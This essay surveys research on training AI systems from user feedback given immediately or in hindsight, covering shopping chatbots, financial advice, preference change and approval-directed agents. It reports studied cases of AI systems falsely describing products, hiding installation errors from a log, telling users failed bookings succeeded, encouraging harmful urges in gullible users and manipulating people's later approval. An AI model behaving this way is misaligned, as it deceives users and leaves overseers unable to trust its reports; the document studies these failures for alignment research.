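In one of their examples, the customer needs 8K resolution and prefers to pay less. In the scores below, an unspecified resolution counts as failing the requirement.

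| Choice | Price | Resolution | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | \$1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77 |
| Option B | \$1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| Option C | \$1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly described options A and C as 8K, but recommended option B as the cheapest 8K set. The customer bought it, for a score of −1. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended option C, for a score of 1. In another example, none of the three televisions was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were, while the hindsight version told the customer that none were. She bought nothing, for a score of 0, the best available.

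The score measures something the chatbot can't improve by talking, but it is crude. Buying the wrong television lowers the score by the same amount whether the television was cheap or expensive, and a customer who buys nothing scores 0 even if a perfect option was available.

### Results in simulation and with people

Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction and utility on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between the two was very large when they trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary reinforcement learning.

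| Training signal | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, 70-billion-parameter simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, 7-billion-parameter simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, since no other result scores below zero. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. Training directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, gave a similar but slightly less extreme result, with a utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for hindsight. The restaurant and course chatbots' ratings also rose during RLHF while their utility fell, and hindsight raised their utility.

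Training on judgements made in hindsight made the chatbots much better, but a score of 0.18 is not high, given that a customer who buys nothing scores 0. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a customer can't score above 0 when no option suits her.

The effect also carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the TrustLLM benchmark's hallucination tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. On HaluEval, another hallucination test, immediate feedback lowered accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, while hindsight left it almost unchanged at 0.58.

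Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the finished chatbots. For each of ten randomly drawn shopping scenarios, they assigned ten participants to the RLHF chatbot and ten to the hindsight one. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, read replies that the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which determined the regret rate.

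| | RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have found nothing wrong with the RLHF chatbot and might even have preferred it. Its rating fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought, while the hindsight-trained chatbot's rating hardly changed. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but not significantly for the RLHF chatbot, so in this task they were informative about the outcome only when the chatbot was fairly honest.

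The study's relevance to verdicts that take years to form is less clear. Participants gave the "later" rating within a single session, which the typical participant finished in under five minutes. They didn't spend their own money on a television or live with a disappointing one. The instructions also stated the requirement, so telling a buyer that her purchase failed to meet it came close to telling her which rating to give. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no option was suitable would have kept them from a good purchase without losing any hindsight points.

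The participants tested the chatbots, but a language model provided the ratings used to train them. To check whether its ratings were a fair substitute for people's, Liang and colleagues showed ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each. The majority's preference matched the model's in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement extends down to 69%.

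### Does the simulation stay independent of the advice?

Liang and colleagues accept that the simulator will make mistakes. The case for simulated hindsight depends on their argument that these mistakes are independent of what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. When the simulator is a language model, they propose to ensure this independence by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

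This works well in the shop. Once the customer has chosen a television, the product table shows whether it is 8K, whatever the chatbot told her. Utility stayed positive even when the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model served as the simulator. A weak simulator seems to be good enough for such a simple question.

Making the simulator independent removes the financial adviser's reward for lying to the client, but not the reward for exploiting the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator doesn't account for plan A being a Ponzi scheme and projects that its 8% gains will continue. Raters see a balance of 136.0 for plan A at the end of year four, against 117.0 for plan B. They approve of plan A, and training makes the adviser more likely to recommend it. The adviser has not deceived anyone, and the simulator had no access to the conversation. But the simulator's error is about a plan, and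 the adviser influences which plan the client chooses. Training will therefore favour whichever plan the simulator overestimates most, just as choosing the highest of 100 forecasts selects the largest error.

Advice can also affect results after the client has made her choice. An adviser might teach her to withdraw her money at the first delayed payment, or persuade her to sit through a loss. Liang and colleagues' formulas represent these effects through her state of mind and later actions. The part of the simulation that models her must therefore have access to the conversation, but the part that models the world must not. This separation is easy to maintain for one purchase but much harder over four years of monthly consultations. A language model that simulates both her and the world may also treat a confident claim about a fund as true, just as she would. Liang and colleagues acknowledge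 that a simple query to the simulator may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

The system can also influence the rating. Their rater remembers the earlier conversation when judging the outcome, so an adviser that has warned its client to expect setbacks may get a better rating for the same 60% loss. Their formulas also hold the user's preferences $\theta$ fixed, although a system could change them.

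The reinforcement-learning version trains a reward model on the hindsight comparisons, then uses it to score the chatbot's new answers from their text, without simulating an outcome for each one. The reward model's errors therefore depend on the chatbot's wording, even if the simulator's errors don't. With enough optimisation, the chatbot could learn to use phrases that the reward model overrates, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye. The results with Llama-2-7B suggest that this had not ruined the chatbot by the end of training, but Liang and colleagues did not test how far the optimisation could go.

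### Raters who see only part of the outcome

Even a perfect simulation helps only with the parts of the outcome that the rater sees. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them and costs \$950, option B has them and costs \$770, and option C costs \$584, with no information about its racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight told her that only option A met her requirement. She bought it and scored $770/950\approx0.81$. In hindsight she could see that it had adjustable racks, but she hadn't been told about option B, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the chatbot's claim that only option A qualified was also false.

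Oracle hindsight would have revealed option B, and in the experiments it narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility more than partial hindsight did. The researchers could provide it because they had written the product table. A client who followed plan A can see what happened to her money, but nobody can show her the real result of the plan she turned down.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. Let $s$ be a complete course of events, $G(s)$ its true value and $o(s)$ the part that the rater observes. She forms a belief $B$ about the rest and rates what she expects the true value to be:

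$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Ordinary RLHF treats her ratings as if they reflected $G$, so it trains the policy to raise $G_{\text{obs}}$.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log file. The assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. For illustration, a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure she can see −5, a hidden failure −8 (because she doesn't know there is anything to fix) and no attempt 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and she thinks a blank log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure, so she values a blank log at $0.1\times(-8)=-0.8$.

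| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.8 |

Training on her ratings favours hiding errors, even though that is the worst choice. This changes only if she suspects a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time, because a blank log then looks worse to her than a visible error. When Lang and colleagues trained policies in a small model of this problem, the policies switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where the theory predicted.

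They call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the policy raises both its rating and the average amount by which the rater overestimates it. An overly suspicious rater causes a different failure, overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to plan the next step. Lang and colleagues prove that, in their model, if ratings based on a fixed partial view favour a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

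Waiting solves this problem only if the rater sees something new in the meantime. If the client of a Ponzi scheme gets a forged statement every quarter, her judgement after four years is based on sixteen forgeries instead of one. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing, but their theorems exclude this case because they assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, not directly on what the AI does. An AI adviser that writes its own reports can mislead the rater in more ways than their model allows.

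A developer who knows what raters can see, and what they tend to assume about the rest, can correct for their limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three of the four, though they attribute one of those to luck. They also prove that, even with this correction, if two goals would lead a rater to give the same ratings to everything she could observe, no number of ratings can show which goal she has. In the installation example, the rater never knowingly observes a successful installation with errors hidden, so her ratings can't show how much she would dislike it.

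### Immediate approval and later regret among Claude users

A study by Anthropic gives some evidence of how real users rate advice that turns out badly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement with Claude's, or lead her to hand Claude decisions that ought to reflect her values. Language models rated the conversations, and on a test set more than 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

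The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. They found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%.

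Sharma and colleagues applied the same analysis to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When there were signs of actual harm, approval varied with the kind of harm. It was well below average when users had taken actions or made moral judgements that didn't reflect their values. In some of the conversations about actions, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to report that it had gone wrong, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." A thumbs-down from these users is effectively a hindsight judgement. But approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of these users went on believing, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.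 They hadn't recognised that these consequences came from bad advice, so they would probably have given another good rating if asked again.

Approval is low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify many of the harmful actions. They also saw each conversation in isolation, so someone who regretted Claude's advice a month later and never mentioned it counts as unharmed. The rates of harm are therefore probably too low. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The study is good evidence that risky conversations can't be identified from immediate approval, but it can't show how often users change their minds.

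The paper also offers some evidence on whether training would make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful deference and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Selecting from more answers didn't change the share of problematic ones much. The reward model, which was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, didn't select for the problematic answers that users seemed to prefer, but it didn't select against them either.

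### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

The UK AI Security Institute did follow people over time, in a randomised trial of 2,302 UK residents reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most participants had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers asked participants about their mood and well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards, and two to three weeks later. About 95% came back for the final survey, for which the researchers paid a higher hourly rate.

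In the final survey, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Their intention to follow it, stated right after the conversation, strongly predicted whether they did. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction.

The immediate effect on well-being did not last. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group on a combined well-being measure (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04). A chatbot trained to improve mood at the end of a conversation would have learned to steer people away from their problems and toward their hobbies, while one trained on well-being a few weeks later would have had no reason to prefer either topic. Giving GPT-4o personal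 information about the user slightly raised well-being at the follow-up, by 0.05 compared with advice given without it.

In the shopping study, immediate ratings of bad advice were too high, whereas here the immediate measure understated the value of talking about a problem. Other experiments find short-lived benefits. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI systems that sought a relationship with the user with ones that avoided it. The relationship-seeking systems made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this effect shrank with repetition, and the systems did not improve people's emotional or social health. Early reactions can therefore be too positive or too negative, so developers can't correct them by subtracting a constant.

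A longer experiment with more frequent ratings could compare each person's early and late reactions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a suitable design. It assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers asked about helpfulness and mood during those weeks, and at the start and end they measured how well participants felt other people understood them.

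The British trial also exposes a weakness in judgements made in hindsight. In the final survey, Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice people had followed made them feel better. Those who reported following it rated its benefit about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who didn't. This gap is weak evidence that the advice worked, because it was just as large in the control group, whose advice concerned hobbies, and discussing a personal problem brought no measurable benefit over discussing a hobby. People who follow advice may be more motivated to change, or more inclined to report that things have improved. Participants could describe how they felt three weeks later, but they couldn't know how they would have felt after a different conversation. Estimating that required a control group, which a developer who trains on individual hindsight ratings doesn't have.

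## How a system can influence the people who judge it later

A control group can show that advice raised people's later ratings, but not whether it did so by improving their lives or by changing the standards they use. A system that advises someone for years has many chances to change those standards. Subtle manipulation means changing what people believe or want, through influence that looks ordinary, so that they later approve of the result. Unlike measurement tampering, it can leave every record accurate. The financial adviser's client could see her true balance of 50.4 and still rate plan A highly, if four years of conversations had led her to believe that every serious investor goes through a 60% loss.

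### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix to "Eliciting latent knowledge." A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible picks a ten-second advertisement to show someone. Five years later, after thinking it over, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes her time to making them. Nothing in her deliberation looks wrong, even to someone who examines it closely.

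They give no ratings, so the figures here are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Future | Rating by the same person, asked beforehand | Rating by the changed viewer |
|---|---|---|
| With the advertisement | 2 | 9 |
| Without the advertisement | 7 | 7 |

Training on ratings collected after five years favours the advertisement by 2 points, even though the advertisement makes the viewer's future 5 points worse by the standards she held before she saw it.

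The argument that training could produce such behaviour has three premises. First, a system's actions affect the person who later judges them. Second, some of those effects raise her approval without improving the result by the standards she held before. Third, training on later approval rewards those effects just as it rewards real improvements.

A system that talks to people can influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term.

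The premise about training follows mostly from arithmetic. A rating of 9 has the same effect on the policy whether the viewer's life improved or her standards changed, so training can reward manipulation that the system doesn't intend. The advertisement doesn't have to work on most viewers either. If it changes the standards of a share $p$ of viewers and leaves everyone else at 7, the average later rating is $7+2p$, while the average by earlier standards is $7-5p$. Even if it changes only one viewer in a hundred, the average later rating rises from 7 to 7.02.

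Christiano and colleagues expect subtle manipulation to be rare by default because it requires very careful selection of actions. But training on late ratings selects actions for their effect on those ratings. Each attempt by trial and error would take five years, but a developer who searched for the action with the highest predicted rating could find the advertisement much sooner.

Getting a model to report what it knows would not necessarily expose the advertisement. A reporter that revealed tampering with a camera still could not distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a separate solution to subtle manipulation.

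### When a change of mind is an improvement

The claim that approval can rise without any real improvement is harder to assess, because people's standards also change for good reasons. A sixteen-year-old who finds statistics pointless might rate a career in it 2, and the statistician she becomes might rate it 9. The paperclip viewer gave the same two ratings, but few people would call the student's teacher a manipulator. The student has learned things she can check and explain to others, and she would probably have come to value them under many different teachers, whereas the viewer's enthusiasm depends on one particular advertisement. Some education fails these tests, though, because schools also pass on tastes and loyalties that pupils can't check and might not have acquired at a different school.

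Taking up a new career can also make someone judge it more harshly than they did before. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he was a poet he would hate the life. The assistant would make him miserable if it followed his earlier standards, but it would never let him try if it went by the standards he would have later.

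Most people would trust an addict's judgement after years of sobriety over her judgement while she was still using the drug. Timing alone can't explain this, because if a system led her to relapse and she then reported being satisfied, hardly anyone would treat her new rating as an improvement on the old one. One explanation uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 distinction between wanting a drug and wanting to be moved by that desire. An addict who wishes she didn't crave the drug already has a standard that favours recovery, even if she would give a sober life a low rating today. This explanation doesn't cover an addict who has no such wish.

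These cases limit the argument's conclusion but don't refute it. Training on later approval rewards both teaching people and manipulating them, so the outcome depends largely on which is easier for the system. Christiano and colleagues worry that manipulating people into being happy with an outcome might be much easier than acquiring the resources those people need, for example by making money in a competitive economy.

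### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues add changing preferences to the standard model of reinforcement learning. Besides the state of the world $s$, their model has a "cognitive state" $\theta$, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect a person's evaluations. An action $a$ can change both, with probabilities

$$\mathcal{T}(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$$

and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same event can therefore be worth 10 to a person today and −100 to the person she becomes.

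In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values each step of doing nothing at 10 and each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values further exposure at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, two exposures total 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing twice. Over three steps, exposure totals 100 and doing nothing totals 30. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for preferences that can change once and never change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the preferences than under any policy that preserves them, changing them is optimal under this rule over a long enough horizon.

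Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem. It can rule out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon may not.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count.

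| Rule | Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | Can reward changing her so that she is easier to please |
| Final | Those she has at the end, applied to every step | Ignores her earlier objections entirely |
| Initial | Those she has at the start | Can lock in her old views or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping her improve her preferences further, and can still reward bad influence |
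| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic | Those she has now, applied only to the next step | Prevents planning and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged | Those of one version of her, chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| Unanimous improvement | Those of every version she could become, all of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

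Judging the whole period in hindsight follows the final rule, which gives the system the most freedom to change people. The final rule favours exposing Bob even over a single step, because the changed Bob values the exposure at 100. The initial rule protects Bob only if the system meets him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the system meets him afterwards, the initial rule favours continued exposure, and if he changed his mind by chance, the system would try to change it back.

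Another example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100, but a nudge energises her, and she then values further nudges at 100. Many people think the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only the ratings and how they change can do both.

The model may leave out whatever distinguishes the two cases, such as whether Diana signed up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice. Their model also can't directly represent a preference about how one's own preferences should change, which Frankfurt's distinction requires. The comparison is therefore a good argument against relying on ratings alone, but it doesn't show that a rule with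 more information would fail.

A defender of the real-time rule could instead accept that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, if the numbers are right. This assumes that 100 means the same amount to both versions of him. If the original Bob could strengthen his objection to −1,000 to protect himself, the changed Bob could raise his own numbers in reply, and the model has no way to decide between them. Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to show that each rule can fail, so the examples don't indicate how often any of the rules would fail. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

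### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn harmful ways to win approval during training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, language models marked conversations as especially good or bad, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those judgements. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

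The roughly 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of conversation. Users in the therapy setting wanted support for a harmful urge, and those in the political setting wanted agreement. Users asking for action advice were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft, endorsed extreme political views, and left out the risks of actions that users were considering. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues found a similar increase in problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

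They then made only a small share of the therapy users "gameable," meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The prompts described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even with only 2% gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while treating the rest appropriately. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. A developer who relied on those tests, or on average behaviour, could easily miss the problem.

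The remedies worked poorly. Safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

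These experiments provide strong evidence that training can lead a system to find and exploit weaknesses in feedback, but weaker evidence about whether it can influence people who judge it later. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and the feedback was immediate. The therapy users already wanted what the chatbot encouraged, so it didn't need to change their preferences. The action-advice setting comes closest to the paperclip case, because users acted on the advice before giving further feedback. But the researchers had specified that users would have a good experience if they took the harmful action, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but training was too unstable for that result to be reassuring.

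A 2026 follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, reused the therapy, advice and political settings, adding non-gameable users to the last two. It found that harmful behaviour still emerged, and that prior safety training increased or reduced it depending on the design of the setting, so such training was not a dependable remedy. The reward again came from a model predicting a simulated user's satisfaction with a chat, which means this study did not test delayed judgement either.

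Studies of real people support parts of the argument. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who interacted with sycophantic AI became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. These ratings were also immediate, so the closest evidence about later approval is still Sharma and colleagues' finding that most Claude users who had acted on false beliefs went on believing them.

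Sycophancy may begin before feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one earlier study found it in models before that training, though a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result. This disagreement matters less for the experiments by Williams and colleagues, who compared the same chatbot before and after training on feedback.

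### Judging a decision by its luck

People also make mistakes in hindsight when nobody has influenced them. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments in 1988 on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Students read about other people's medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient either recovers or dies. The students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good. The students whom Baron and Hershey asked felt that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, even though they did.

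Averaging over many cases greatly reduces the error. Suppose a sound investment plan earns an average rating of 7 and a slightly worse plan earns 6, while luck moves individual ratings up or down with a standard deviation of 3. If luck is normally distributed and independent between clients, the worse plan gets the higher rating about 41% of the time when one client on each plan is compared. With the average of 100 clients on each plan, this happens less than 1% of the time. But a hundred people who invest in the same fund during the same four years share most of their luck, so their ratings provide little more information than a single rating.

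Outcome bias may not be a serious problem for a developer who wants good results on average. Blaming one doctor for an unlucky death is unfair, but if ratings rise in proportion to how good the results are, the policy with the best average results still gets the highest average rating. Ratings that aren't proportional to results can favor the wrong policy. For example, raters who punish losses much more than they reward equal gains would train an adviser to be overcautious.

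Manipulation doesn't average out, because the action itself causes the error. The later rating of an action $a$ is

$$h=v(a)+m(a)+\varepsilon$$

where $v(a)$ is the value of the result by the person's earlier standards, $m(a)$ is the approval added by changing her, and $\varepsilon$ is luck, which averages zero. With enough cases, the average rating approaches $v(a)+m(a)$. For the paperclip advertisement this is $2+7=9$, and without the advertisement it is $7+0=7$.

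More data can even make the problem worse, because training can then pick up manipulation that is too weak to show up in a small sample. The advertisement that works on one viewer in a hundred raises the average rating by only 0.02. If luck gives individual ratings a standard deviation of 3, a few hundred ratings would be far too few to detect that difference. With 180,000 ratings for each option, the difference would be about two standard errors, enough for training to start favouring the advertisement fairly consistently.

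Christiano and colleagues suggest averaging the ratings of the viewer's possible selves instead. Before seeing an advertisement, she doesn't know how different ones would affect her, so she has no strong preference among them. Almost all of her possible selves would still dislike a future devoted to paperclips. If 99 of them rate it 2 and one rates it 9, the average is 2.07, well below 7.

This average can also go wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, so the average would favour the judgement of the mad over that of the sane person breathing normal air. They propose giving more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to, but they aren't sure this can work. Asking the viewer before she has seen any advertisement would avoid choosing among her possible selves, but she would have to judge a future that hasn't happened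 yet.

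## Judging predicted outcomes in advance

To judge an outcome before it happens, people need a prediction of it, either their own or a model's. The financial adviser's client could compare predictions for plan A and plan B on the day she opens her account, before the adviser can change her standards.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) proposes an agent that is guided only by what a person would think of each action. For every action it could take, the agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate it after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If $h(s,a)$ is the rating the overseer would give action $a$ in situation $s$ after a few hours' thought, the agent chooses

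$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[\,h(s,a)\,]$$

This looks like the rule for choosing the plan with the highest forecast balance, except that the agent forecasts an opinion about the action instead of forecasting a result.

In chess, for example, a program that aims to win plays the strongest move it can find, even if every human would call it a blunder. An approval-directed program plays the move its overseer would pick after long study. With approval direction, an action therefore has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the less able of the two limits how good the agent's decisions can be.

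The overseer doesn't have to rate most actions, because the agent predicts what he would think of them. This saves work and lets one person oversee many agents at once. The imagined overseer can also spend hours on a choice that the agent makes in a second, with assistants and powerful computers to help him. He could also rate the steps of the agent's thinking, such as which lines of play to explore next in a game. Christiano expects that a system built from billions of well-judged small choices could be much smarter than its overseer.

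The proposal is attractive mainly because such an agent's failures should be easy to notice. If the overseer rates superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly, which he should soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may pursue it hard and conceal the problem. This argument is plausible if the overseer is merely lazy, but less convincing if he makes consistent mistakes, because an agent that takes the highest-rated action will find the actions he overrates. Christiano acknowledges this and suggests making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it would not look for such actions. He thinks the most important open question is probably whether an intelligent agent can work this way without goal-directed parts.

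The overseer's ratings also need to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead gives the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, because it adds only a little time, the agent takes the detour.

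More time to think isn't always better. Someone who imagines reflecting for a very long time might end up with different priorities or lose interest in the real world. Christiano considers a few hours at a desk under normal conditions much safer. This shorter period avoids some of the problems with changing standards, but it leaves the overseer little time to work out an action's effects in ten years.

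### Forecasting first, then judging

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues give the work of predicting consequences to a model. Their procedure combines an outcome predictor with human ratings:

1. Record what the system observed, what it did and what followed, and train a predictor on these records.
2. For a new decision, use the predictor to forecast the results of many possible sequences of actions.
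3. Show people some of these forecasts and ask how good each predicted future looks.
4. Train another model to predict their ratings, so that the system can search through far more sequences than people could review.
5. Carry out the sequence with the highest predicted rating.

The adviser's developers would train the predictor on records of past clients. For a new client, the forecast might include her balance each year, how often she could withdraw money and how well she slept. She rates several forecasts, and the system looks for the plan whose forecast she would rate highest.

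The procedure uses hindsight about facts and foresight about values. The predictor learns from what really happened to earlier clients, but the new client judges the predicted results before anyone acts. If $f(x,a)$ is the forecast for a client in circumstances $x$ who follows plan $a$, and $u_0$ is her rating of a forecast today, the system maximises

$$u_0\big(f(x,a)\big)$$

A system trained on hindsight judgements maximises $g(x,a)$, a prediction of the rating she will give four years later. Suppose she would rate a 60% loss 1 out of 10 today, but four years of conversations with the adviser would raise that rating to 9. An accurate $g$ gives plan A a 9, while $u_0$ gives it a 1. The developers can use the same archive in both cases, and only the date of the judgement differs.

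This procedure avoids the main limit on approval-directed agents. The client can approve a plan because its forecast results are good, without understanding why it would work, so the system can use plans that no person would have thought of. But the chosen plan may work in a way that nobody understands, so Christiano and colleagues want the predictor to report any tampering it knows about.

The forecast also has to cover everything the client would care about. A longer forecast can cover more, but it makes her more likely to overlook a line that should worry her.

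### Decoupled feedback

The client's rating of a forecast is decoupled feedback, meaning feedback from someone who hasn't been affected by the action or outcome they are rating. Her rating after four years of plan A is not decoupled, because plan A and the conversations that went with it have shaped her. Under decoupled feedback, the advertisement that turns its viewer into a paperclip enthusiast doesn't get a higher rating for doing so, because the rater hasn't seen it.

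Foresight is the simplest way to decouple feedback, but there are others. A client who followed plan B could rate a forecast of life under plan A, even four years later. Her judgement might be more mature than a new client's, and plan A would not have influenced her. Christiano and colleagues rely on this separation between the person who evaluates a possible future and the people who live in it, but note that the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of everyone in that future.

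Judging predicted outcomes in advance isn't enough if the adviser has already influenced the judge. Suppose a client has used the adviser for two years and now rates forecasts for the next two. She rates them before the new plan is carried out and can influence her, but the adviser's earlier advice has already helped form her beliefs. If developers reward the adviser for everything that follows from its actions, it can still gain by preparing her to like the forecasts it will show her later.

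Decoupling also does nothing about measurement tampering. An independent judge who sees only forged statements is no better informed than the client.

### How foresight turns back into hindsight

Even a procedure that collects every rating in advance can use hindsight judgements. This is most likely when the forecast describes a life that the rater finds hard to assess. Suppose that under one plan the client will sell her house in ten years, move to a community with unfamiliar beliefs and give it most of her savings. She can't tell from the forecast whether she will have found something valuable or fallen under someone's influence. The forecast also shows that her future self is delighted, so she may be tempted to defer to that self's judgement, which is made in hindsight.

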